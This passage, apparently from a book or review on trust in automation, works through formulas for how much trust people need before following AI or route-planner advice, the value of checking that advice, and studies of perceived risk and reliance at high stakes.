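Effort also makes required trust depend on the stakes, even when the losses are equal. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models a person who either accepts a recommendation or puts in the effort to solve the task. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to show that a rational person's required trust is *q* − *e*/(*G* + *L*), where *e* is the effort of deciding alone, in the same units as *G* and *L*. If *e* is 1 for the doctor, she requires 0.65 when *L* is 10 and 0.69 when *L* is 100. Greater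 stakes push required trust up towards *q*, because the effort becomes small compared with what she could win or lose. When little is at stake, even a person who never makes mistakes can do better by accepting less accurate advice. If she has one unit to win or lose and deciding alone takes half a unit of effort, she should accept any advice that is right more than three times in four.

Holstein and colleagues call the result over-reliance built into the incentives, and they propose paying people a bonus for solving a case correctly on their own. A bonus equal to the effort cost divided by *q* brings required trust back to *q*. In a test with 180 people who classified distorted photographs, a bonus offered only where the AI was unsure reduced over-reliance, but a flat bonus on every photograph led people to pursue the bonus at the expense of their accuracy.

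### Paying to check

The driver on her way to the airport can also pull over and look at a live traffic camera before deciding whether to follow the planner. Suppose this takes a time *c* of one minute and always shows whether the side road is clear. She then takes the side road only when the advice is right, but she spends the minute either way, so her average gain is *pG* − *c*.

Checking is better than ignoring the planner when *p* is greater than *c*/*G*. It is better than following the planner unchecked when the losses it prevents, (1 − *p*)*L*, are greater than *c*. She should therefore

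- ignore the advice if *p* < *c*/*G*,
- check it if *p* lies between *c*/*G* and 1 − *c*/*L*,
- follow it unchecked if *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

With *G* at 10 and *c* at 1, the limits are:

| Loss if wrong | Required trust with no check available | Ignore below | Follow unchecked above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

When a driver can use a camera to check a planner's suggestion, the driver needs very little trust in the planner to find the suggestion worth checking, but a great deal to follow it without checking. Only the second amount depends on how much the driver would lose if the suggestion were wrong.

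Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derived the same limits for scientists who can ignore, verify or trust a paper according to its author's reputation. He adds that if a check takes more than *GL*/(*G* + *L*), nobody should check, and Coleman's single threshold applies again. For the driver, that limit is five minutes when *L* is 10 and about nine when *L* is 100. Medicine has used a similar scheme for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a doctor withholds treatment if a disease is unlikely enough, treats without testing if it is likely enough, and tests in between. The probability there is that the patient is ill, not that an adviser is right, and the test can be unreliable or harm the patient.

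A perfect check helps the driver most when she is indifferent between following the planner and ignoring it. If she would otherwise ignore it, the check gains her *pG* on average, and if she would otherwise follow it, the check saves her (1 − *p*)*L* on average. These amounts are equal at Coleman's threshold, and the further her trust is from it, the less the check helps. Coleman similarly wrote that people seek information to move their estimate away from the point of indifference.

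Checking is therefore poor evidence of distrust. A driver who thinks the planner is right 95 times in 100 would follow it to the airport if there were no camera, because 0.95 is above the 0.91 she needs. With the camera, she should check, because she now needs 0.99 to go without checking. She can also start checking more often because the camera has become quicker to use, while her opinion of the planner stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that beyond some point, the more a person monitors someone, the less she trusts them, which may be true of monitoring a friend but need not be true here. Her checking also doesn't make the planner choose better roads. In James's model of an employer and a worker, a monitored worker is more likely to do the job properly, so checking changes the chance of a good result as well as revealing the result.

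Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on what else needs checking. In Kuhle's model, readers have a fixed amount of attention, and AI makes papers easier to write. As papers multiply, each check takes attention from more competing papers, so readers give up more by making it. Eventually they verify only a tiny share and trust or ignore nearly all the rest on reputation alone. Someone who asks a chatbot a hundred questions a day is in a similar position. At a loss of 100, she would check advice she trusts at 0.95 if it came alone, but might accept it unchecked if it came with ninety-nine other answers. Kuhle notes that the process reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing.

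*PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates people who read a mixture of human and AI answers and have a limited budget of effort for checking them. Users who run out accept answers they would have preferred to verify. The simulated users checked 34.5 per cent of answers, against 70.2 per cent in a version without the budget. These figures show what the simulation's assumptions imply and are not direct evidence about real readers.

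### Checks that make mistakes

Few checks are as good as the camera. Suppose the driver glances at a second navigation app instead, which takes 12 seconds, or 0.2 minutes. The app warns her about a share *d* of the bad roads the planner suggests, but it also warns her off a share *f* of the good ones. If she does whatever the app suggests, her average result is

*p*(1 − *f*)*G* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*.

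Subtracting the result of following the planner unchecked shows when the glance is worthwhile:

*d*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c* + *fpG*.

The left side is the loss she avoids by catching bad advice. The right side is the cost of checking plus the gains she gives up by rejecting good advice. Kuhle considers checks that miss errors but not checks that reject good work, and those wrong rejections can determine whether checking is worthwhile.

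Let the app catch 60 per cent of bad roads and reject 10 per cent of good ones, and let the driver's trust in the planner be 0.9. With *G* at 10, the average results in minutes are:

| Loss if wrong | Follow unchecked | Check and obey the app | Ignore the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 100 | −1.0 | 3.9 | 0 |

When a wrong turn would lose a driver ten minutes, checking the advice saves her 0.6 minutes on average but loses her 1.1. The look itself takes only 12 seconds, and the other 0.9 minutes come from good roads she turns down, so she should not check. On the airport run, checking saves her 6 minutes on average and still loses her 1.1, so she should. Checking becomes worthwhile when a wrong turn would lose her about 18 minutes.

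An app that rejected every road would catch every bad one, so *d* means little without *f*. If the two are equal, the app's warnings carry no information. In Zerhoudi's simulation, a check is right 80 per cent of the time, so *d* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.2. Such a check would be better for the driver than the app on the way to the airport, where catching bad roads matters most, but worse on an ordinary errand, because it rejects twice as many good roads as the app does.

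An imperfect check is also not worth making when she hardly trusts the advice. When the loss is 10, she should ignore the planner if her trust in it is below 0.32, follow it unchecked if her trust is above 0.83, and consult the app in between. When the loss is 100, those limits rise to 0.82 and 0.98. If she gives the planner a 60 per cent chance of being right, she should consult the app on an errand, but stay on the main road to the airport without checking the app. A perfect check at the same price would be worth making in both cases.

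People can often choose how carefully to check automated advice. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker decides how deeply to verify an AI's work. Shallow checks find the obvious errors, while deeper ones require recalculating the result, consulting outside sources or asking an expert. In one of the paper's example cost formulas, going from half depth to full depth costs 40 per cent more than going from no check to half depth. Higher stakes can therefore lead people to check each piece of advice more thoroughly, as well as to check more of the advice they receive.

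### Marsh's cooperation threshold

Computer scientists have tried to write programs that compare the trust an agent has with the trust it needs. In 1994, Stephen Marsh proposed a *cooperation threshold* for artificial agents deciding whether to work with one another. *And so, to Calculations*, an open textbook chapter explaining the model, reduces the idea to two questions: how much trust do you have in a situation, and how much do you need?

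Marsh answered each question with a formula:

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

cooperation threshold = importance × perceived risk / (perceived competence + general trust)

An agent cooperates if its situational trust is above the threshold. *General trust* is its overall trust in the other agent, *utility* is what it expects to gain, and *importance* is its sense of how much the situation matters. Trust runs from −1, for complete distrust, to just below +1. Marsh excluded +1 because it would mean blind trust, which involves no thought and so, in his view, is not trust.

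Suppose the driver's general trust in her planner is 0.7, its perceived competence is 0.8 and the utility of a faster trip is 0.8. On a Sunday outing, with importance at 0.5 and risk at 0.2, her situational trust is 0.28 and the threshold is 0.07, so she follows the planner. On the way to hospital, with importance at 1 and risk at 0.9, her situational trust is 0.56 and the threshold is 0.60, so she doesn't follow it.

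Any positive value for importance would give the same decision here, because importance multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Marsh also considered a version in which importance lowers the threshold, because an urgent job has to get done. He regarded both views as valid, and both fit the hospital run.

General trust also appears on both sides, so a doubt about the planner counts twice, which the 1995 definition of risk was meant to prevent. Marsh found a worse problem with negative values. In a risky situation, a distrusted partner with little competence can get a negative threshold, which is absurd, and he suggested that removing trust from the threshold formula might be sensible. The deeper weakness is that the numbers are not tied to gains and losses. A perceived risk of 0.9 has no definite meaning, whereas Coleman's *L* is an amount that someone could lose.

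### When the advice puts savings at stake

The trust people require depends partly on the share of their wealth at risk. In the simplest theory, a purely rational investor accepts any bet that wins on average, but Jøsang and Lo Presti point out that real people do not stake everything they own on such bets.

Their model begins with the average gain, as Coleman's does. If failure costs the whole investment and success returns a profit of *g* for each pound invested, the bet wins on average when *p* is above 1/(1 + *g*). For a bet that doubles the money, that is 0.50. They then add a curve for the largest share of wealth a person would expose at each level of *p*:

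share of wealth = *p*^(*k*/*g*),

where *k* is higher for more cautious people. Turning the formula around gives the required trust for a given share, which they call the cut-off probability:

required trust = share^(*g*/*k*).

Take a person with *k* at 10 who is considering a chatbot's advice on an investment that would double her money or lose it all:

| Share of wealth exposed | Required trust |
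|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.63 |
| 10 per cent | 0.79 |
| 50 per cent | 0.93 |
| 100 per cent | 1.00 |

If she thinks the chatbot has a 90 per cent chance of being right, she should follow its advice with a tenth of her savings but not with half. Jøsang and Lo Presti call the 0.9 her *reliability trust*. They define *decision trust* as how far reliability trust is above or below the cut-off, on a scale from −1 to 1. Hers is about 0.51 for a tenth of her savings and −0.04 for half. A negative decision trust is a trust shortfall, which she can remove by investing less, even if the chatbot becomes no more accurate.

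Coleman's formula doesn't capture this because it treats a loss of £10,000 as ten times as bad as a loss of £1,000, whether or not £10,000 is all a person has. But the curve is only an illustration. Jøsang and Lo Presti chose it without experimental data, and it gives odd results for small sums. When the investor risks one ten-thousandth of her wealth, she needs trust of only 0.40, although a bet at those odds loses money on average. That may be acceptable in a description of behaviour, since people do buy lottery tickets, but it is a fault in a guide to sensible investing.

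### What the arithmetic omits

A single value of *p* doesn't show how sure a person is of it. Suppose one driver has found the planner right on nine of ten trips, and another on nine hundred of a thousand. Both put *p* at 0.9, so the calculation for a single trip is the same for both. After one more bad road, the first driver's figure falls to 0.82 and the second's barely changes. If the trip requires 0.85, only the first driver stops following the planner. She also has more to learn from checking, which the formulas for a single decision leave out. Zerhoudi's simulated users do track this uncertainty, because each holds a range of possible accuracies that narrows with experience.

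*p* can also be wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models the time workers save with AI, and includes a worker who thinks the AI makes a tenth of the errors it really makes. The worker saves about 12 minutes per task by checking less, but ends up losing 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. If we measured only the time spent on the task, the worker's misplaced trust would look like a success.

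Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, studied people who receive AI advice and then decide how much more information to buy. Advice never makes their final decisions worse on average if the world can be in only two states, but it can if there are three. In their example, a patient may be at low risk, be seriously ill, or have a condition that makes treatment harmful. Advice can make a doctor sure enough to skip tests that would have improved the decision. Skipping them is rational for the doctor because it saves their cost, but the patient may be worse off.

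Many people mind losing more than they enjoy winning. If losses weigh twice as heavily as gains, the driver's required trust rises from 0.50 to 0.67 when *G* and *L* are both 10, and from 0.91 to 0.95 when *L* is 100. For a doctor who would otherwise have to decide alone, with equal payoffs, the required trust stays at *q* because her own errors also weigh twice as much. But no fixed multiplier fits everyone. Jøsang and Lo Presti cite evidence that people take risks at long odds yet buy insurance against large losses.

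Blame and regret can go into the formulas as extra losses. If following bad advice would cause the driver regret as bad as losing five minutes, her required trust on the errand rises from 0.50 to 0.60. But regret is hard to measure separately from the refusal it is meant to explain.

Other motives can't be reduced to a fixed value. Jøsang and Lo Presti describe a one-dollar lottery ticket that loses ten cents on average, and suggest that people buy it for a thrill worth perhaps eleven cents. A second ticket doesn't double the thrill, so a ticket's value depends on more than the odds and the prize. Players in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's games wanted better odds when the outcome depended on a stranger than when it depended on chance, so they seem to have cared about who caused the loss. Jøsang and Lo Presti also quote Falcone and Castelfranchi, who describe dangers that a person finds intolerable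 however unlikely they are and however large the reward. If the loss is unlimited, the required trust in Coleman's formula is 1, which no route planner can reach. But a driver who refuses a planner's side road for fear of a fatal crash still takes the main road, where she could also be killed.

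## What makes following advice seem risky

How much trust a person needs before following advice depends on what she could lose, but she can act only on the loss she imagines. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, a definition taken from an international safety standard. Perceived risk is the person's own judgment of that probability and severity.

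Coleman's formula treats a wrong turn that always causes a ten-minute delay the same as one that causes a hundred-minute delay one time in ten, but a driver who dreads the long delay may need more trust to risk it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have described how people see risks using dimensions such as *dread*, meaning how severe a hazard's consequences tend to be, and how much people know about the hazard, according to *Toward an Integrated Assessment of Risk Perceptions*. Neither dimension is a probability, so a person can find a chatbot risky because she has no idea how it works, even if she has no view on how often it is wrong.

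The usual measures capture different parts of risk. Studies of driving have asked people how safe they feel, how worried they are, how likely they think a crash is, and how concerned they are about injuring someone. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues instead define the risk of using automation as the share of tasks that fail while it is switched on, which measures the actual likelihood of failure but not its severity. Bodily signals are too crude to replace questions. In *On road trust and perceived risk in level 2 automation*, drivers' skin conductance gave the clearest response to risky events, but researchers could distinguish that response from normal levels in fewer than half of the events.

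### Kinds of loss

A chapter on risk in the book *Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* lists nine kinds: financial, performance, physical, psychological, social, time, ethical, privacy and security. The survey in *Safety Nudges* (2026) measures chatbot users' concern about wrong facts, harmful advice, manipulation, bias, privacy and over-reliance. Most of these concerns are about what a chatbot might do wrong, not what a person might lose. A wrong fact about a medicine could harm someone's health, while one about a film would do almost no harm. We therefore can't infer much about perceived risk from a person's worry about wrong facts until we know what she wants the facts for.

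The kinds of loss also differ in when a person would find out about them, as these examples show:

| Kind of loss | Example with a chatbot | When the person would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | It recommends too high a dose | Often within hours |
| Financial | It recommends a poor pension fund | Perhaps decades later |
| Privacy | Medical details from the chat leak | Perhaps never |
| Reputation | It invents a source for her report | When a reader looks for the source |
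| Blame | Her employer asks why she followed it | After the advice has already done harm |

Privacy is hard to include in a theory about following advice, because a person who types in her symptoms has exposed them whether or not she follows the reply. The risk instead affects whether she asks at all. The risks of blame and a damaged reputation depend on what other people think of the machine. An accountant whose clients dislike chatbots could lose their respect by following a chatbot's advice, even if the advice was sound.

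In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) measured several of these worries. They asked a representative sample of 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine using a chatbot for a health problem, then rate their agreement with ten statements about its risks, such as "it could leak private information". The average rating was 3.54 out of 5. Ratings were similar for conditions that are easy to discuss and for more sensitive ones, although a leak about an eating disorder would presumably hurt more than a leak about anaemia. One possible reason is that averaging ten risks hides a change in any one. It is also unclear whether people who agreed that something "is a risk" thought it was likely, serious or both.

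### The road, the planner and the driver

A driver may reject a route planner's suggested side road because the road floods, because the planner is often wrong, or because she dislikes taking chances. The review *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* (Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker, 2022) separates these reasons. *Situational risk* comes from the circumstances, such as the flooding. *Relational risk* comes from depending on a particular machine. The term is broader here than in Das and Teng's work because it includes unintentional failure. *Risk-taking propensity* is a person's general readiness to take risks.

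Stuck and her co-authors report a strong negative relationship between relational risk and trust. This is unsurprising, because thinking it risky to depend on a planner is nearly the same as not trusting it. The 1995 model leaves the adviser out of perceived risk, so situational risk sets required trust, and relational risk belongs with held trust. Testing the comparison between required and held trust therefore takes a separate measure of situational risk. Stuck developed questionnaires for both kinds of risk in her doctoral thesis.

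Measuring risks with separate questionnaires does not guarantee that people judge them separately. *No Risk No Trust* (2019) gave people introductory information about how reliable an automated car was and varied how risky the driving situation was. Participants reported the least relational risk when they had read that the system was highly reliable and when the situation was safe. The information should affect relational risk, but the effect of the situation is harder to interpret. People may reasonably expect a car to perform worse in difficult traffic, or they may feel uneasy and give worse ratings on every question.

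An experiment's design can also mix the two risks. Ebinger and colleagues had 40 people drive a simulator with an automated system, and participants trusted it less on a high-risk drive than on a low-risk one. The high-risk drive had heavy rain, poor visibility and a warning that half of each participant's pay depended on how they drove. Those risks are situational, but the car also swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, which is a reason to doubt the car. The high-risk drive also always came after the low-risk one. The drop in trust could therefore be a response to the weather, the money, the swerves or the order.

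A single question can be ambiguous in the same way. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people consult a simulated AI financial adviser and then rate on one seven-point scale how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

Risk-taking propensity can be measured on its own, but it may not be a single trait. The chapter in *Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* divides it into financial, physical, recreational, social and ethical kinds, so a keen mountaineer might avoid financial risk. Risk-taking propensity may also have little to do with trust. Houser and colleagues (2010) found that people's attitudes to risk predicted how much they invested in games of chance, but not in equivalent games where the return depended on another person.

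People's willingness to take risks can also change. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, report three experiments in which people took fewer risks when a machine did more of the work, and more risks when the machine was more reliable. Their *sense of agency*, the feeling of being in control of what happens, changed in the same direction. A driver may therefore be cautious partly because the car does most of the driving.

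### What makes a situation call for trust

Detweiler and Broekens (2009), in *Trust in Online Technology*, propose that four elements create a person's need for trust. She has a goal that depends on someone else's actions, she lacks control over those actions, she is unsure of the other's ability, and she is unsure of the other's benevolence, meaning their willingness to do what she needs. Perceived risk follows from these elements. If she had full control, or were certain of both ability and benevolence, she would not need trust.

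They combine the elements in a formula. They drop benevolence for technology, since a machine strictly has no willingness, which leaves

trust needed = goal intensity × (1 − control) × (1 − ability) − propensity to trust.

Suppose the driver on her way to hospital rates the intensity of her goal at 1, her control over the planner's choice at 0.2, its ability at 0.7 and her propensity to trust at 0.1. She needs trust of 0.14. On a Sunday outing with a goal intensity of 0.3, the required trust is slightly below zero, so she needs none.

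In the formula, as in the 2007 article by Schoorman, Mayer and Davis, control reduces the need for trust. But the formula counts doubt about the planner twice, which the 1995 definition was meant to prevent. If the driver lowers her opinion of the planner's ability from 0.7 to 0.5, the trust she needs on the hospital run rises from 0.14 to 0.30, while the trust she has presumably falls. The need is highest when she rates its ability at zero, yet Detweiler and Broekens write that someone certain of another's inability needs no trust, because she will look elsewhere or change her goal.

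To test the model, the researchers built a website for an imaginary software agent that would invest users' money, and asked visitors how much they would let it invest. To study the effect of ability, they showed visitors a graph of the agent's past performance, credited either to a verified source or to the software itself. They also let only some visitors undo their choice of amount, to study the effect of control. Afterwards, visitors answered two questions on each element of the model.

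Neither change had a significant effect on any answer. Detweiler and Broekens emailed hundreds of people and paid for a search advertisement that appeared more than 20,000 times, but only 26 people finished. More than half of them spent less than a minute on the main page, so they may not have noticed the graph's source or the undo button. With about six people in each version of the site, the experiment could have detected only very large effects. It gives almost no evidence about whether control or ability changes the need for trust.

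The answers did correlate with one another. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, the correlations were:

| Answers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ability and trust | 0.613 |
| Risk and trust | −0.684 |
| Ability and risk | −0.418 |

People who saw more risk reported less trust. Detweiler and Broekens take this as support for their model, but it also fits nearly every other theory of trust. Their questions measured how much trust people had, while the model is about how much trust people need.

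### Why the correlations settle little

As with the surveys of online shoppers, these correlations cannot show whether perceived risk lowers trust or distrust raises perceived risk. Researchers have assumed both directions. *The Interplay between Human and Machine Agency* (2017) cites a finding by Pavlou that trust influences perceived risk, then proposes that perceived risk reduces trust. Reani and colleagues assume in their statistical model that trust lowers perceived risk.

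Perceived risk and trust may share a cause. In *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, drivers rated both after other vehicles merged or braked in front of them. The two ratings were highly correlated, and the motion of the nearby vehicles explained most of the variation in each. A car that cuts in sharply can make a driver feel unsafe and doubt the automation at the same time, without either feeling causing the other.

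Reani and colleagues randomly varied whether the adviser had a human photo, a human name and a friendly style. This changed how human-like people found the adviser but did not directly change their trust, so the evidence linking trust to perceived risk still comes from ratings that people gave in one sitting. The link was also weak. Perceived risk had a correlation of −0.12 with *cognitive trust*, which concerns competence, and +0.08 with *affective trust*, which concerns warmth. Their fullest model explained about 7 per cent of the variation in perceived risk.

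By contrast, a correlation of −0.684 among 26 people is consistent with a true value from about −0.4 to −0.85, a range that excludes −0.12. The two studies probably measured different things, though both called them risk. When people are asked about an investment, they may think about the risk of the market, which has nothing to do with the adviser.

Risk can even increase trust over time. *Risk and trust in social exchange* describes an experiment in which people came to trust partners more when they exchanged favours without a binding agreement than when they negotiated terms. The lack of a guarantee gave partners a chance to show they could be trusted. The partners were people, but a driver also has to take some risk by relying on a planner to learn much about it.

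### How wording changes perceived risk

Researchers get better evidence about cause when they change what people read about a machine but keep the machine the same. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), some people read that automated vehicles were high-risk, some read that they were low-risk, and some read nothing about risk. The high-risk information lowered trust and the low-risk information raised it. When the vehicle then made errors, perceived risk rose more steeply among people who had read nothing about risk than among those who had read the high-risk information, perhaps because the errors did not surprise the second group.

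Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested messages about chatbots that give health information. Of 500 American adults, 384 read a series of cards. Each card named and explained a risk, showed a health conversation in which a chatbot went wrong, and described the problem. The other 116 saw no cards. Everyone then read the same five chatbot conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness, with the usual small notice that AI can make mistakes.

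People who had read the cards rated their trust in chatbots at 2.73 out of 5 on average, against 3.13 for those who had not, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (*d* = −0.45). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the people who had not read the cards trusted chatbots more than the average person who had. Both groups saw the small notice, so the result shows only what the detailed messages add to it, not whether the notice itself has an effect.

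Some cards came from a general list of chatbot risks and others from a list specific to health. The health cards lowered trust more than the general cards did (*d* = −0.26), although both used health conversations as examples. The two lists describe different risks, so this difference may not be an effect of wording. Cards that explained how chatbots produce their answers had no clear additional effect.

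The cards did not make people surer about when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that chance could easily produce. Confidence rose among people who had done well on a short quiz about AI and fell among those who least enjoy thinking hard. Lower confidence is not necessarily worse, since the people who knew least about chatbots had started out the most confident. Several participants wrote that they would now verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

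Zhou and colleagues measured trust and confidence, not perceived risk, so the cards may have worked in more than one way. Their trust scale covered whether people thought chatbots were honest and competent, which is close to held trust, and whether they would act on a chatbot's advice. Willingness to act would fall if held trust fell, but also if the cards made people think of worse losses and so require more trust. Ratings of honesty and competence fell too, so at least part of the change was in held trust. We can't tell from the experiment whether required trust also rose. The researchers tested people only once, right after they read the cards, while the examples were fresh.

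Risk communicators usually advise giving people numbers, because "two patients in a thousand instead of one" is more informative than "double the risk", even when both describe the same drug. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody can give such numbers for a chatbot, because people can ask it anything and its answers vary. A message can still describe where harm is likely. In their experiment, the cards made people less comfortable using a chatbot, relative to a search engine, for medical questions and for help living with an impairment. The cards made no clear difference for companionship, where a wrong fact may matter less.

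### Why perceived risk differs from actual risk

A chatbot's wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one, which makes it harder to notice than a broken link. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' experiment knew that chatbots made errors but not "how convincingly it could be presented as facts". Another had thought some of the example answers were fine until the cards explained what was wrong with them. People who judge an answer by how it reads will therefore tend to underestimate the chance that it is wrong.

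Familiarity might have a similar effect, though the evidence is mixed. In *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, experienced drivers were less sensitive to risk and trusted the automation more. But Reani and colleagues found that people who rated their own financial knowledge highly saw slightly more risk in the adviser's recommendation. Beets and colleagues surveyed Dutch adults and found that those who had used chatbots saw more benefits in them than those who had not, but did not see clearly more or less risk. Knowing a subject can make people aware of what might go wrong, while using a machine without problems can make them stop thinking about the risks.

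People easily discount losses that arrive late. A driver finds out about a traffic jam in minutes, but someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about a mole may not find out for a year, and until then the advice will seem good. Beets and colleagues suggest this discounting as one reason perceived benefits mattered more than perceived risks in their survey. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived benefits went with a rise of 0.51 in people's intention to use a chatbot, while the same rise in perceived risks went with a fall of only 0.14. The survey did not test this explanation, and respondents were imagining the illness.

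People can also overestimate risk. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' experiment took an example about privacy to mean that a chatbot could retrieve a real person's medical records. Someone who believed this would need more trust than the actual risk calls for, and might refuse harmless diet advice.

Some losses fall on people other than the one who follows the advice. Several participants told Zhou and colleagues that they understood the risks themselves but worried about other users. A manager who lets a chatbot reject job applicants loses little if it is wrong, because the harm falls on the applicants, who may never know why they were rejected. How much the manager weighs that harm depends partly on whether anyone will hold him responsible, and another participant said that "no one has yet decided who is liable if the AI is wrong".

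## Whether people rely less when more is at stake

Higher stakes can make people less willing to follow automated advice, either by raising the trust they require or by lowering the trust they have. Suppose a driver's trust in her route planner is six out of ten and an ordinary errand requires five, so she follows it. On the way to hospital, she refuses to follow it. The trust she requires may have risen to seven while her trust in the planner stayed at six, which is a *rising requirement*. Or she may still require only five, but worry has made her doubt the planner and her trust has dropped to four, which is *falling trust*. A passenger would see the same refusal in both cases.

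The planner is no less accurate on the hospital run, so a driver who starts to doubt it there is judging it less accurately than before, while one who only demands more of it can still judge it correctly. Evidence that the planner is as good as ever might restore the doubting driver's trust. It would do little for the demanding driver, who already believes that and would need either a better planner or a way to limit the damage from a wrong turn.

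Higher stakes could reduce reliance by raising the trust people require or by lowering their trust in the adviser. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the stakes without changing the adviser, and measure trust separately from reliance. Reliance should fall either way, but trust should stay the same if only the requirement has risen. Researchers can also compare people who report equal trust. If the requirement has risen, those facing higher stakes should still rely less.

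### Six services with the same odds

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 students in Germany to imagine running a business and decide whether an algorithm or human experts should carry out its service. Each student saw one of six services, ranging from choosing recipes for meal boxes to reading MRI scans. The researchers told every student that the algorithm succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the experts 60 per cent. Students earned four euros for a success, whichever service they saw.

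A card drawn from a pack decided the outcome. The algorithm's pack held seven winning cards out of ten and the experts' pack held six, so choosing the algorithm was worth €2.80 on average and choosing the experts €2.40. To maximize expected winnings, a student should have chosen the algorithm every time, since the scans and recipes did not affect the cards.

Concern for the imaginary patients is no reason to choose the doctors either. In a hundred scans, the algorithm would make 30 errors and the doctors 40. If an error does the same harm whoever makes it, the trust required to rely on the algorithm equals the accuracy of the alternative, here 60 per cent, however high the stakes. Leaving the pay aside, the doctors are the better choice only for someone who considers a machine's error more than a third worse than a doctor's.

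Before choosing, each student rated how serious the consequences of the decision could be, from 0 to 10:

| Service | Average seriousness | Share choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.42 | 54% |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 45% |
| Choosing recipes | 7.87 | 61% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.33 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 76% |

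Across the three most serious services, 51 per cent of students chose the algorithm, compared with 71 per cent across the other three. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2 per cent of the time. The differences between individual services are much less certain, because each service had only 22 to 25 students.

The services also differ in how familiar people are with their automation. Forecasters have used computers for decades, while few students are likely to have ridden in a driverless taxi, so the stated 70 per cent may have seemed more believable for weather than for driving. When Filiz and colleagues regrouped the services by how often machines already do the work, 68 per cent chose the algorithm for the three more automated services and 53 per cent for the rest. That gap is nearly as wide as the one for seriousness, although chance could more easily explain it.

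In a regression, the share of students choosing the algorithm fell by 3.9 percentage points for each extra point of rated seriousness. The two groups' average ratings differed by about 2.5 points, so seriousness would account for about 10 of the 20 percentage points between them. Imprecise ratings may have made the estimate too low. The students who gave high ratings tended to be the ones who had read about scans, driving and criminal cases, so the regression still partly compares different services, although Filiz and colleagues argue that it avoids this problem by using only the ratings. They acknowledge that a better test would vary the seriousness within one service, for example by comparing scans for a deadly disease with scans for a milder one.

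Nobody asked the students how much they trusted the algorithm, so both explanations remain possible. Students may have trusted it less because they did not believe that software reads scans correctly 70 per cent of the time, or they may have believed the figure but required more trust because they thought it worse for a machine than for a lawyer to misjudge a criminal case.

The earlier studies that Filiz and colleagues review disagree with one another. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people's reported distrust of algorithms varied with the task. Renier and colleagues described to participants algorithms that wrongly denied people a job or a loan, among other things, and varied how much the victims lost. The size of the loss did not affect how strongly participants wanted the algorithm improved, which is a separate question from whether they would have used it.

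### Studies that measured trust as well

In their driving simulator, Ebinger and colleagues recorded trust as well as reliance. Eight times in each 15-minute drive, they asked drivers how much they trusted the system at that moment. They also counted how often drivers took over the controls, and used eye-tracking glasses to see how much of the time drivers watched a video instead of the road:

| Average | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
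|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time watching the video | 42% | 27% |

These are large changes, but the rain, the threat to pay, the car's slight swerves and the fixed order of the drives could each have contributed to the drop in trust. Ebinger and colleagues argue that trust in automation usually grows with use, so going second should have raised trust, if anything. That is a fair reply about the order, but the swerves could still have lowered trust.

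A third drive, with no rain and no threat to pay, gives some idea of how much the steering could matter. The car twice veered into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by 31 per cent among drivers who experienced this early in the drive and by 35 per cent among those who experienced it late, compared with a 34 per cent drop between the low-risk and high-risk drives. These drops aren't strictly comparable, because the swerves were much stronger in the third drive and its percentages compare ratings just before and just after them. Still, drivers lost a lot of trust in a car that steered badly, even when nothing else had raised the stakes. Required trust may also have risen in the rain, where a mistake can do more harm, but we can't tell from the averages whether drivers with equal trust took over more often there.

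A survey of clinicians comes closer to showing that people need more trust when they see more risk. Shamszare and Choudhury (2023), in *Clinicians’ Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 265 American healthcare workers in 2021, about a third of them registered nurses. Those who saw more risk in AI were less inclined to use it in clinical decisions. A person one standard deviation above average in perceived risk was about a third of a standard deviation lower in inclination to use AI (a coefficient of −0.347). Perceived risk had no significant relationship with trust. This is what we would expect if clinicians who saw more risk needed more trust before using AI and did not have it.

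The rest of the survey fits that explanation less well. If clinicians compare their trust with a requirement, those with more trust should be more willing to use AI at any given level of risk. But the relationship between trust and use was weak, at 0.109, and could easily be due to chance. Whether clinicians expected AI to reduce their workload mattered more, with a coefficient of 0.660 with trust and 0.739 with use. Shamszare and Choudhury measured trust with a single question. Only 17 per cent of respondents had used AI in their practice, so most were describing decisions they had never faced.

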